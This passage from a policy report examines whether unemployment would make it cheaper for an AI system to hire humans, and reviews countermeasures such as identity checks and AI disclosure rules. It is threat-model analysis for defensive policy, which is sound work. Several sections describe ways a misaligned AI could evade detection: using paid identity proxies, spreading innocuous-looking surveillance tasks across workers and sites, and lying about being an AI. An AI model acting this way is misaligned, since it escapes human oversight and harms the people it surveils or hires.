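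Until recently, the largest wars seemed to be an exception to the pattern for farm prices. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, attributes this to an earlier study's export price index, which updated the weight of each product as a country's exports changed. A country may export less coffee as war approaches, so the index mixed price changes with changes in exports that the coming war might have caused.

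Ciccone used the same data, from 118 low- and middle-income countries between 1957 and 2007, but kept the weights fixed. With fixed weights, a rise of one standard deviation in the change in farm prices reduced the risk of a civil war starting by about 30 per cent. With changing weights, the effect was generally less than half as large and could have been due to chance. Fixed weights are better for measuring the effect of prices, but the result calls for some caution because it depends so much on how the price index is weighted.

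These studies are about pay more than unemployment, and about fighting on a scale that needs many recruits. In Ciccone's data, a conflict counts as a civil war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. The studies are weaker evidence about a recruiter who needs only a few people.

### More unemployment, fewer attacks

Berman and colleagues studied unemployment directly by combining labour surveys with military records of attacks in about 365 districts of Afghanistan, 99 districts of Iraq and 78 provinces of the Philippines. As in the Colombia study, they compared changes within each place over time and controlled for countrywide trends.

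In all three countries, higher unemployment went with fewer attacks on the government and its allies. Taken alone, the Afghan result could easily be due to chance, and the Iraqi one is only moderately strong. The three results are more convincing together, because even on the least favourable assumption about how they are related, chance would produce them only about 2 per cent of the time. There was no clear link between unemployment and attacks that killed civilians.

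The result is surprising because fighting destroys jobs, which should make violence and unemployment rise together even if unemployment had no effect on recruitment.

Berman and colleagues suggest several reasons why the opposite happened. Insurgents may fight harder over prosperous areas. People may also join a cause they believe in only once they can feed their families, so jobs could increase recruitment. Or checkpoints and walls may reduce attacks while raising unemployment, because they also keep goods from reaching markets and people from reaching work.

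The remaining explanation is that armies often pay for tips, and people with less income may accept less for them. If a household's income falls from $10 to $5 a day, a $100 reward goes from ten days' income to twenty. In Malaya in the 1950s, the British offered rebels money to surrender, with more for higher ranks. An informer whose tip led to a rebel's capture or death got 75 per cent of what that rebel would have received for surrendering. In later wars, American agents also paid with gifts such as medicine, tools and travel visas.

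To narrow down the explanations, Berman and colleagues measured the share of attacks on government forces and their allies that killed no civilians, which was about 92 per cent in Iraq. Insurgents usually try to avoid killing civilians because they depend on them not to inform. But a fighter who waits near a road to set off a bomb risks getting caught. If troops are well informed or have many checkpoints, he may prefer a bomb with a sensor, which can also kill passing civilians.

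In densely populated parts of Iraq, a larger share of attacks killed civilians when unemployment was higher. The pattern was similar in the Philippines, though mainly in the later years of the data. This suggests that insurgents were under more pressure when unemployment was high, but the pressure could have come from either informers or security measures.

The walls and extra checkpoints that American forces set up in Baghdad during the 2007 troop surge probably don't explain the Iraqi result. If they had caused both the unemployment and the drop in attacks, the link between the two should have been strongest in the period that included them, but it was weaker than before. Earlier checkpoints could still have had an effect.

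#### What the three wars leave open

This study has no data on the number of tips or what armies paid for them, so the idea that unemployment made information cheaper is an interpretation. The same is true of the idea that poor coffee harvesters became cheaper to recruit in Colombia.

The study also counts attacks rather than recruits, so unemployment could have brought in more volunteers while making it harder for them to attack. Berman and colleagues accept that unemployment may cause some extra violence, but conclude that other effects outweighed this in the three wars. If the insurgents already had enough fighters, extra volunteers might not have shown up in the data.

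Unemployment in a violent district might also have fallen without anyone finding a job, if most of the people who fled were of working age. The researchers think this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

These results therefore contradict the studies of farm prices less than they first seem to. The Colombian study used price changes that came from outside the conflict, whereas checkpoints, raids and fighting all affected unemployment in Iraq. The Colombian study is thus better evidence of what happens when people lose income. The results from Iraq and the Philippines are more useful for showing that violence depends on what the authorities know as well as on how many people are willing to fight.

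### Former fighters in Liberia

In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Blattman and Annan (2016) avoided many of these problems by running an experiment with former fighters in Liberia who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. The programme offered men farm training, counselling and the supplies they needed to start farming.

Fourteen months after the programme ended, men who had accepted the offer did more farm work and made more profit from it. They also spent less time on illegal work, though they had not necessarily given it up.

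During this period, a war in neighbouring Ivory Coast created demand for mercenaries. The men from the programme showed less interest in that work. This evidence is unusually relevant to the claim about recruitment, because recruiters were looking for men and the experiment had changed what the men could earn peacefully.

Some of the men never got their supplies and were expecting a cash payment later instead. They reduced their illegal work and their interest in mercenary work more than the other men did. Training without supplies or money seemed to do little. The missing supplies were probably unplanned, so this comparison deserves less weight than the main one.

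The expected payment may have worked better than past help because a man who left for the war could miss it. In the simple version of Becker's model, such a payment affects his choice, unlike Brazil's unemployment benefits, which continued after an arrest and so cancel out. If a man would go to war for $500 with no payment at stake, he would want $700 if going meant losing a $200 payment.

Blattman and Annan conclude that even small changes in what peaceful work pays can affect illegal and mercenary work, especially if the rewards are ongoing or expected in the future. In a richer country, a job that starts next month or a benefit they would lose if convicted could similarly deter someone who has been laid off. Two people with equally little money today may therefore ask a recruiter for very different amounts.

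The experiment is better evidence that work and money affect recruitment than that they affect how much recruiters must pay. Interest in mercenary work is not the same as going to war, and nobody tested how much more a recruiter would have had to offer. The participants had also fought before, and a laid-off office worker without that experience may never consider an offer that a former fighter would take seriously.

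### When unemployment produces more informers than helpers

Poverty can give a hidden recruiter more willing helpers and also more people who would report it for money. Suppose the recruiter approaches strangers one at a time until somebody accepts. If a share *a* of them accept and a share *b* report the offer, it has to approach 1/*a* people for each recruit, so on average

**reports per recruit = b / a**

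| Situation | Accept | Report | Reports per 100 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layoffs | 5% | 1% | 20 |
| After layoffs, with little reward for reporting | 10% | 1.5% | 15 |
| After layoffs, with a well-known reward | 10% | 3% | 30 |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate that the recruiter is safer only if unemployment raises the acceptance rate by a larger proportion than the reporting rate.

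A public advertisement is different because its whole audience sees it, however soon someone accepts. If unemployment raises the share of people who report an advertisement from 1 to 1.5 per cent, an audience of 1,000 makes 15 reports instead of 10. When the recruiter needs only one courier, the extra people who accept are no use, so unemployment makes advertising riskier for the recruiter. A recruiter who needs hundreds of people could still benefit overall.

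People who need money have a financial reason to report only if somebody pays for tips and they know about the reward. The armies in these wars had budgets for tips, but a worker who finds an online errand suspicious may not know whom to tell. Where a reward exists, it could easily be more than the pay for a $25 errand. The worker could also collect both by doing the job and then reporting it.

Informers also need something to report. People in a village may know which of their neighbours are fighters and where they sleep. Someone hired online may know only a username and an address, and an unwitting proxy doesn't know there is anything to report. This favours a careful AI recruiter, though reporting a username may be enough to get the AI's account closed.

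Fear can keep people quiet even when the reward for informing is large. In a captured order, al-Qaeda in Iraq told its members to stop killing people but made an exception for spies. An AI system would have to hire somebody to intimidate informers, and that person could also inform on it.

Unemployed people might also blame the authorities for their job loss and refuse to help them. Such silence should have made it easier for insurgents to carry out precise attacks, but Berman and colleagues found little sign of this in Iraq and the Philippines. People laid off because of AI might even be more willing to report a recruiter they suspected of being an AI.

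How a recruiter treats its helpers also affects whether they report it. A helper who expects another paid errand next week has something to lose by reporting the recruiter, much as the Liberian men had something to lose by going to war. Helpers don't have that reason to stay quiet if the recruiter hires them once and then cheats them.

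## How much cheaper unemployment makes hired help

The studies of crime and war suggest that losing income makes some people more willing to take illegal or dangerous work, but none of them measured what those people would charge. Economists have much better data on ordinary pay. Using these data in the cost formula suggests that doubling unemployment would make a lawful errand only a few per cent cheaper. The effect on the price of dangerous tasks is much less certain.

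### Unemployment in late 2026

US unemployment in November was 4.03 per cent before rounding, the lowest since January 2025, according to Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*. It fell even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, as Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026) notes. More detailed figures for October come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026):

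| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Unemployed | 7.1 million (2.0 million of them for 27 weeks or more) |
| Working part time but wanting full-time work | 4.8 million |
| Outside the labour force but wanting a job | 6.0 million |

So about 18 million Americans wanted a job or more hours, roughly one in ten of those who were working or wanted to work. The broadest official rate was lower, at 7.9 per cent, because it leaves out most of the third group.

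The second group, part-time workers who want full-time jobs, may be the most useful for short errands, but it is shrinking. Their number fell 8 per cent in November and was 19 per cent lower than a year before, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026). An economist at the jobs site Indeed attributed the fall to employers giving existing staff more hours.

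Unemployment also varies by occupation. In October it was 5.6 per cent among people who drive or move goods for a living and 2.1 per cent among managers and professionals. An AI system that wanted a parcel collected would therefore already find a larger share of couriers and drivers out of work than the headline rate suggests. However, courier firms had added 71,000 jobs since February, so these workers also had more lawful job offers.

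The International Labour Organization projected that 186 million people worldwide would be unemployed in 2026 (Lennon, 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*). Many more people have work that barely supports them. About 2.1 billion work informally, with little job security or social protection, and nearly 300 million workers live on less than $3 a day.

### How much of it is due to AI

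US employers have blamed AI for a growing share of job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that the firm counted 20,992 cuts attributed to AI in November and 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year. The eleven-month total was 21 per cent of all announced cuts and 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025.

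Even if all 142,393 people had lost their jobs and none had found another, they would have added less than 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate in a labour force of 171 million. Total announced cuts were also 41 per cent lower than in 2025, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026).

Announcements are an imperfect measure of AI's effect. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and some cuts are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Counts of announced cuts also omit people whom companies never hired because software could do the work. That may affect young people most. The global youth unemployment rate edged up to 12.4 per cent in 2025, with some of the steepest rises in rich countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World youth unemployment rate rose last year*,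 though slower economic growth also contributed.

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab looked for AI's effect in the mix of occupations. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most exposed to it. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that they found mostly stability 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) notes that the faster change began before AI was widely used at work.

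The Yale study is more than a year old, and AI agents can now do far more office work. Yet employment in professional and business services, where one might expect job losses first, grew by 269,000 in the year to October 2026.

### Forecasts of mass unemployment

Forecasters differ mainly in how far ahead they look and how fast they expect displaced workers to find other jobs. Berger expects US unemployment to keep falling until at least early 2027. The International Labour Organization expects it to rise in the medium term.

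In August 2025, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that wide adoption of AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of American workers. They expected unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point during the transition, because most displaced workers would find new work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years.

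Amodei's forecast still has more than three years to run, so a rate of 4 per cent in late 2026 does not refute it. He knows more than most people about what AI models will soon be able to do, but that doesn't make him an authority on how quickly companies will lay people off or new jobs will appear. His upper figure of 20 per cent is still useful here as a severe case, because it is five times the current rate.

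### The wage curve

People in areas with high unemployment tend to earn less than similar people elsewhere, a relation the economists David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald called the wage curve. Their 1994 book *The Wage Curve* used surveys from about a dozen countries to compare pay across regions, allowing for differences in workers' education, experience and other characteristics. In almost every country, they found an elasticity of about −0.1, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in the unemployment rate, such as from 5 to 5.05 per cent, goes with pay about 0.1 per cent lower.

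For larger changes, the formula is

**new pay = old pay × (new unemployment rate / old unemployment rate)^−0.1**

If unemployment doubles, pay falls by about 7 per cent (2^−0.1 ≈ 0.933). A task that paid $25, the median on RentAHuman, would then pay about $23.30.

The effect on pay depends only on the ratio of the new unemployment rate to the old one, so a rise from 4 to 8 per cent lowers pay by the same percentage as a rise from 8 to 16. Each extra percentage point therefore lowers pay by less than the one before. Going from 4 to 5 per cent lowers it by about 2.2 per cent, while going from 15 to 16 lowers it by 0.6 per cent.

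Later work suggests that the curve may be a little flatter. Peter Nijkamp and Jacques Poot reviewed 208 estimates in 2005 and put the average at about −0.07, after correcting for researchers' tendency to publish clear results more often than weak ones. The curve tends to be steeper for young and less educated workers, who may be more typical of people who run errands. But even at −0.2, doubling unemployment would lower pay by only 13 per cent.

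In a 2022 paper, Blanchflower, Alex Bryson and Jackson Spurling find that underemployment and the share of all adults without a job have been better guides to pay in the United States since the 2008 recession than the unemployment rate. So AI could hold down pay by cutting people's hours, even if the unemployment rate hardly moved.

### What unemployed people will accept

The wage curve mostly describes people who have jobs. People out of work lower the pay they will accept only slightly as the weeks go by, according to the best-known study of this.

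Alan Krueger and Andreas Mueller surveyed about 6,000 people receiving unemployment benefits in New Jersey, starting in autumn 2009, when jobs were very hard to find. Every week, for up to 24 weeks, they asked each person the lowest pay they would accept. This reservation wage started close to what people had earned before and fell by only 0.05 to 0.14 per cent a week. At those rates, someone who first wanted $25 an hour would still want at least $24 after half a year.

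Krueger and Mueller suggest that many people misjudge their chances or stay attached to their old pay. The drop was concentrated among older people and those with savings, so need does not seem to have been the main reason for it.

This may understate how cheaply an AI system could hire someone, for two reasons. The people in the study had benefits to live on, and accepting a bad job could mean giving up the search for a better one, which isn't true of an errand. A laid-off accountant might refuse an office job at $25 an hour but collect a parcel for $15, because the afternoon was free anyway. This fits the earlier finding that when local unemployment was high, people on a site for very small tasks accepted lower pay during working hours.

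### The cost of a $100 task

The cost formula from the start of the report is (w + r + s + v)/q + pL. Suppose an AI system hires someone to collect a parcel. Pay, w, is $25. The errand looks innocent, so the risk premium, r, is zero. Finding a worker and checking the work (s + v) together cost $10, and half of all attempts succeed, so q is 0.5. The expected loss from exposure, pL, is $30. All these numbers except the $25 are invented to illustrate the formula.

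Each attempt costs $35 and half succeed, so a success costs $70 on average. Exposure adds $30, which brings the total to $100. If unemployment doubles, pay falls to $23.30 and the total falls to about $97.

| Change | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|
| None | $100 |
| Unemployment rises from 4 to 8 per cent | $97 |
| Unemployment rises from 4 to 20 per cent | $93 |
| Workers do the errand for nothing | $50 |
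| Chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | $74 |
| Chance of exposure halves | $85 |
| Chance of exposure doubles | $130 |
| Workers are suspicious and want $50 extra | $200 |

Other starting numbers would give other totals. But if unemployment changes only pay (w), doubling unemployment would save at most about 7 per cent, because pay falls by that much and the other terms in the formula stay the same.

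Small changes could also wipe out the $3 saving. The task would cost more than before if the extra applicants were slightly less reliable and q fell from 50 to below 48 per cent, or if the chance of exposure rose by more than a ninth, perhaps because more people had seen the advertisement. If people short of work turned up more reliably and q rose to 60 per cent, the cost would fall to about $85, and most of that saving would come from reliability rather than lower pay.

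### Cheaper risk

For illegal tasks, unemployment would make little difference to the cost unless it lowered the risk premium. The $400 camera job that Russian recruiters offered included a premium of perhaps $375. With the other numbers unchanged, that job would cost $850 per success.

There is some evidence on the related question of how much people want to be paid for physical danger. In 2003, W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy reviewed studies from around the world and found that people with 10 per cent more income want about 5 to 6 per cent more for the same danger. If legal risk worked the same way, a person whose income halved would accept about a third less for taking it. The camera would then cost roughly $610 per success instead of $850.

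Unemployment wouldn't necessarily produce this large saving. The studies compared people with lastingly different incomes, whereas a layoff may be temporary. A recruiter who needs only one person can also look for somebody who is already poor. Seven million Americans are unemployed in an ordinary year, so many people's incomes have already halved. Another 7 million unemployed would make such people easier to find, but wouldn't make any one of them cheaper to hire.

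The wage curve cannot explain the reported tenfold gap between what Russia's recruiters offer Ukrainians and what recruits in Western Europe get. With an elasticity of −0.1, unemployment would have to rise ten billionfold to cut pay by 90 per cent. Whatever causes the gap matters far more to a recruiter than the unemployment rate does. At a tenth of the price, the camera would cost $130 per success.

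### When more willing people matter

Unemployment may have a larger effect on the number of people who would accept a task than on the price. Even so, doubling unemployment would not necessarily double the number of willing people, because many of them already have jobs.

Suppose 5 per cent of unemployed people and 0.5 per cent of people with jobs would accept a questionable but not obviously criminal job. These shares are invented, including the assumption that being out of work makes a person ten times as likely to accept.

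| Unemployment rate | Willing people in a labour force of 100,000 | Chance of finding anyone in a labour force of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 680 | 49% |
| 8% | 860 | 58% |
| 20% | 1,400 | 76% |

In this example, doubling unemployment increases the number of willing people by about a quarter. At 4 per cent unemployment, 480 of the 680 willing people have jobs. Similarly, most of the men laid off in Brazil who faced prosecution would have faced it even if they had kept their jobs.

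An AI system that needs one parcel collected in a city gains nothing from having 860 candidates instead of 680. Ordinary errands on RentAHuman already drew dozens of applications. Extra candidates matter more in remote places. In a village with a hundred workers, doubling unemployment raises the chance that at least one will accept the job from about 50 to nearly 60 per cent. The AI system could also pay somebody from elsewhere to drive there.

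High unemployment could help large plans most. Suppose an AI system needs 800 people in the same city on the same day. At 8 per cent unemployment, it can hire them at $25 each, for $20,000. At 4 per cent, the same offer leaves it 120 people short, so it has to raise pay for everyone. If a 1 per cent rise in pay attracts 1 per cent more people, it needs to offer a little over $29 each, or about $23,500 in total. If pay attracts as few extra people as it did on Mechanical Turk, it needs to offer about $127 each, or about $100,000 in total, and unemployment would then save it far more than the wage curve suggests. But a plan with 800 helpers is hard to keep secret, and the plans in published threat models mostly need only a few people.

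Unemployment can make people with scarce skills easier to hire. If only 200 people in a country can repair a certain machine and 2 per cent of them are out of work, four are available. AI that took over much of their work could raise that number to forty. But people who lose their jobs also lose their keys and passwords, so hiring them helps only when their skill is useful outside the workplace.

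A recruiter for clearly illegal acts often cannot advertise openly and has to approach people one by one. Even a recruiter who needs only one person then benefits from a larger pool of willing people, because finding one takes fewer approaches and less time. Fewer approaches also make exposure less likely, unless the share of people who report the offer rises too.

### Beyond ordinary unemployment

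All of this evidence comes from lawful jobs and fairly ordinary unemployment, mostly in countries where people without work get some income support. Mass unemployment without that support could have very different effects.

The best argument that mass unemployment would make recruitment suddenly cheaper is that people would lose their usual sources of support at the same time. In an ordinary recession, a laid-off worker can draw benefits, borrow from a sister who still has a job, or drive for a delivery app. If a fifth of workers lost their jobs and expected never to get them back, the sister might be out of work too, savings would run out, and so many people would be driving that none of them would earn much. People hold out for their old pay partly because they hope to earn it again, and without that hope they could accept just enough to cover their next meal.

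In Brazil, arrests rose once benefits stopped, which suggests that running out of money matters more than being out of work. A smooth curve fitted to ordinary recessions would miss an abrupt change like this. Wages could also change abruptly. In a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, they can rise for a long time while machines take over more tasks, then collapse once machines can do them all.

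The Great Depression gives some reason to doubt that mass unemployment would make pay collapse. US unemployment rose from about 3 per cent in 1929 to about 25 per cent in 1933, and the unemployed had very little public support for most of that time. Hourly pay in manufacturing fell by about a fifth, but prices fell by about a quarter, so an hour's pay bought at least as much as before. The pay figures cover people who kept their factory jobs. Casual workers probably did worse, and they are more like the people an AI system would hire.

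South Africa has had extremely high unemployment for decades. Using data from 1993, Geeta Kingdon and John Knight found a wage curve there with about the usual slope. This suggests that the relation can hold at unemployment rates far above those in most rich countries, although many South Africans without work still have a relative's wage or pension to live on.

Even a collapse in pay would have a limited effect on the cost of ordinary errands. If pay for collecting the parcel fell from $25 to $5, the cost per success would fall only from $100 to $60, because the AI system would still have to pay for searching, failed attempts and the risk of exposure. The same 80% fall in pay for the camera job, from $400 to $80, would cut the cost per success from $850 to $210. The possibility of a sudden drop in pay is therefore a much stronger reason to worry about illegal tasks than about errands.

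Governments might also prevent the desperation that the argument depends on. When US unemployment jumped above 14 per cent in April 2020, Congress had already added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and most of those eligible received more than they had earned at work. They had less need to accept $25 from a stranger than before they lost their jobs. But the extra $600 was a temporary emergency measure, and Congress let it lapse after four months.

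## Measures that could make recruitment harder

If need makes people easier to recruit, a government can give unemployed people more money or create more jobs. It can also act on the other terms in the cost formula, (w + r + s + v)/q + pL, by making hirers easier to identify, payments easier to trace and suspicious offers more likely to reach the police. These narrower measures cost far less, but several work only if the AI system uses a legal marketplace or has an owner whom a court can punish.

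### Income support and jobs

Income support raises w and r, because people with enough to live on want more money for running an errand or taking a risk. In 2020, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Paying that supplement to each of the 7.1 million Americans unemployed in October 2026 would cost about $220 billion a year. If people then wanted $50 instead of $25 to collect a parcel, the errand that cost an AI system $100 in the earlier example would cost $150, which a system that can afford $100 can probably also afford.

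The effect on illegal work could be larger. If people treat legal risk like physical danger, doubling someone's income would raise the extra pay they demand for taking that risk by 40 to 50 per cent. In Brazil, benefits reduced prosecutions of laid-off workers, but only while the payments lasted, so short-term support might just delay the problem.

Job programmes have a mixed record in reducing crime. In a 2014 study, the criminologist Sara Heller followed 1,634 teenagers from violent parts of Chicago, some of whom had won a part-time summer job in a lottery. Over 16 months, police arrested the winners for violent crimes 43 per cent less often than the rest, but arrests for other crimes, such as theft, did not clearly fall. This suggests that the jobs improved the teenagers' self-control more than they reduced their need for money.

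A 2005 law in India promised rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year. Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann found that violence in areas with a Maoist insurgency rose at first when the scheme arrived. They think villagers began giving the police more information, which led to more police attacks on the insurgents. A job programme may therefore raise p, the chance of exposure, as well as wages. Another study found less violence in the longer run, mainly in states that ran the scheme well.

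Income support reaches people whom a recruiter might approach on Telegram, where marketplace rules don't apply. However, most of the money goes to people who would refuse a suspicious job anyway.

Supporters can defend these policies without the argument about AI. Benefits keep people housed and fed while they look for work, which is a good reason to pay them even if no AI system ever hires anyone. On this view, any effect on AI risk is a bonus, and designing benefits around it could do harm. For example, stopping benefits after a conviction would give people more to lose by committing a crime, but it would also leave people who had been convicted without money, and so easier to recruit again.

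### Checking who posts the task

A marketplace could check hirers' identities before letting them post. This would raise s a little for everyone. It would also raise p for dishonest hirers, because the police would have a name to start from. If each check cost $2 (an invented figure), checking ten million hirers would cost $20 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the $220 billion.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a possible model. It makes online marketplaces collect names, addresses and payment details from businesses that sell to consumers. But the rule doesn't cover people who buy labour, and it exempts small companies, which would include a three-person firm like RentAHuman.

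An AI system could get round an identity check by paying somebody to open the account. RentAHuman's suspicious listings already included four for "identity proxies", at a median of $60 an hour. If an hour's pay bought an account that posted 20 tasks, the check would add only $3 to the cost of each task. The larger obstacle is that the police could find the account holder and ask who paid.

Identity checks would also improve screening. The seven rules that Mehta and Deshkumar tried on RentAHuman caught crude abuse, but a filter has little to detect when each task looks innocent. Jurist gives the example of an agent that pays one worker to note when somebody leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address the same person visits in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is outside a house at night. Together, the answers show where the person lives and works. A marketplace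 that knew all three tasks came from one hirer could compare them, but not if the agent spread them over three sites. Sites could share their records, though this would somewhat reduce the privacy of ordinary customers.

### Telling workers that an AI is hiring

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty falls on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into use, not on the user. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

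The rule seems to cover an AI that hires people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it to agents that negotiate, sign contracts or make purchases. Such an agent has to disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will deal with people, the provider has to design it to disclose this wherever contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

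Disclosure has to come at first contact, according to *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A line in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is "I am a digital assistant". Luna, the agent that ran the San Francisco shop, told applicants it was an AI only when they asked, so it would have broken this rule if it had hired in the EU after August.

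Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious to people that they are dealing with an AI. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the test as "almost no doubt left". RentAHuman does not seem to meet it. Although the site is famous for AI hirers, humans post most of its listings, so workers there have plenty of doubt about whether a hirer is an AI.

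The rule has several gaps:

- A marketplace that only passes on AI-written listings has no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages it to help people recognise them.
- Open-source AI systems have to comply, but a model or tool that someone publishes as a component does not. The duty then falls on whoever builds an agent from it, possibly a hobbyist whom no regulator will ever find.
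- Providers outside the EU have to comply if people use their system's output there, but incidental or unforeseeable use is not enough on its own.

Disclosing that the hirer is an AI would probably reduce the number of applicants, as the experiment with jobseekers suggests. Naming the AI's user may be more useful. If an agent started hiring people without its user's knowledge, a worker who had been given the user's name could ask the user about the job, and the user could stop it. But both measures depend on the agent following its provider's instructions, and a misaligned AI might lie about what it is or whom it works for.

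#### State laws in the United States

No general federal law in the United States requires AI hirers to disclose that they are AI, and the state laws fit them poorly. Since 2019, California has banned people from using a bot to mislead others online about its artificial identity to encourage a purchase or sale. Hiring a freelancer could count as buying a service, but interviewing someone for a job may not. Disclosure laws in Utah and Maine protect consumers, whereas a worker is a seller of labour.

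Illinois comes closest, having required employers since January 2026 to notify people when they use AI in recruitment or hiring. That duty covers employment, so it probably doesn't apply to someone who pays a stranger for one errand. It also depends on the employer knowing what the agent is doing.

### The EU's rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive is more about pay and security. It requires countries to presume that a platform worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists further rights, including information about automated systems and human review of important decisions. Platforms must also declare work in the country where it takes place.

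About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and many earn less than the minimum wage, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). A courier with guaranteed pay and sick leave has less reason to run a stranger's errand for $25. But a platform that has to employ its couriers may hire fewer of them, and those left out would have more reason to look for errands elsewhere.

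Most of these workers will have to wait, because a directive doesn't bind private companies until a country passes its own law. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write this one into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) also lists Lithuania. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Workers in the 23 countries that missed the deadline still depend on existing national rules, some of which are fairly strong. Spain has presumed since 2021 that delivery workers are employees, and Belgium adopted its own presumption in 2023.

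According to Parekh and Bell in *EU Platform Work Directive*, the directive covers any platform work done in the EU, wherever the company is based. But its duties fall on the platform, not on the AI system that hires. A company counts as a platform only if it organises the work and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions. The operator of a site where customers' own AI agents choose the workers might argue that it does neither.

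### Payment checks

A hirer that avoids legal marketplaces still has to pay people, unless it intends to cheat them. RUSI found that Russia's payments to saboteurs are most vulnerable when cryptocurrency is exchanged for cash. The Canadian teenager who got about $600 in Bitcoin had to travel from Denmark to Poland to exchange it. In another case, three saboteurs received money from the same broker's wallet, so tracing one payment could have led investigators to the other two.

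RUSI wants governments to enforce identity checks at small exchanges and cash desks, and to require the desks to use wallet addresses that investigators can audit. Investigators have to visit each desk to record its address, and the operator can change it with a few clicks. Better checks would make exposure more likely and might also raise the extra pay recruits demand for the risk. They could work just as well against an AI system that pays in cryptocurrency, because its helpers also need money they can spend. But nobody has tested how many recruits the checks would deter, and Russia's recruiters already pay in cash and second-hand cars too.

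Identity rules can also shut out poor workers. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that about 1.3 billion adults had no bank or mobile-money account. A lawyer wrote in Jurist that he tried to join RentAHuman from Iran and found that bounties were not available there. He argues that compliance software often blocks more people than sanctions law requires. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates the problem. Someone who can't use legal sites has worse alternatives and may turn to a recruiter who pays in cash.

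One remedy is to check the payer more strictly than the worker. Another is to require few checks for small payments, up to a set limit. But a limit high enough to help many poor workers, such as $1,000, would also let through most of the sabotage payments RUSI describes.

### Warnings and rewards

RUSI recommends warning the groups that recruiters target most, including recent migrants and teenagers, and placing some of the warnings around cash desks and on exchange sites. Participants in its workshop wanted people to know that recruiters treat helpers as expendable and won't protect them. A warning that recruiters often don't pay might also influence people who don't take the risk of prison seriously. However, campaigns aimed at migrants could make the public more suspicious of them, and RUSI thinks Russia recruits Ukrainians partly to create that suspicion.

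RUSI also recommends rewards for reporting recruitment attempts, but gives no evidence that they work. Research on company fraud offers some support. In a 2010 study of large American frauds, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. But a courier who sees only a parcel has less to report than an employee who may have seen years of accounts.

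Even a small increase in reporting could matter more than any likely change in pay, because exposure could be so damaging to a misaligned AI. Rewards for reporting should appeal most to people short of money, as armies paying for tips seem to have found, so unemployment could make these rewards more effective.

The main side effect of paying workers to report suspicious tasks would be false reports. Suppose ten of 100,000 errands serve a criminal purpose. If workers report half of those and 1 per cent of the innocent ones, the police get about 1,000 false reports along with five correct ones. Paying only for reports that prove correct would help, but someone could still post a suspicious task and have a friend report it for the reward.

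### Liability and the responsibility gap

Krook examines who would be guilty, mainly under UK law, if an AI agent organised a crime by hiring people. He calls the problem a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for cases where a machine causes harm and nobody has enough control over it to be held responsible.

The legal gap comes partly from the innocent agent principle, under which a court convicts the planner of a crime and not the unwitting helper. But an AI system is not a legal person and can't have a guilty mind in law, so if it planned the crime by itself, there may be nobody to convict.

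Krook introduces three scenarios:

- **A misaligned agent.** A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme with hired workers. The user did not intend a crime, and the developer did not foresee one.
- **An unknown user.** Someone hides their identity, and no record shows what they told the agent. Courts can't tell whether the agent was misaligned or obedient. The police may have a strong incentive to blame the workers, who are the only people they can identify.
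- **Many agents.** A user's agents hire further agents, which hire people. Each branch knows only part of the plan, like a cell in a terrorist organisation.

His full analysis adds two scenarios, one in which a user deliberately bypasses an AI's safeguards and one in which a group of users shares control. For each of the five scenarios, he considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would be liable. He finds clear liability in one of the 20 combinations, possible liability in ten and none in nine. Five of those nine are the AI agent, which can't be liable under current law, so the count overstates the gap. The gap is clearest in the misaligned agent scenario, because the worker is the only party a court might convict, and only if the worker knew enough.

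| Party | What Krook proposes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
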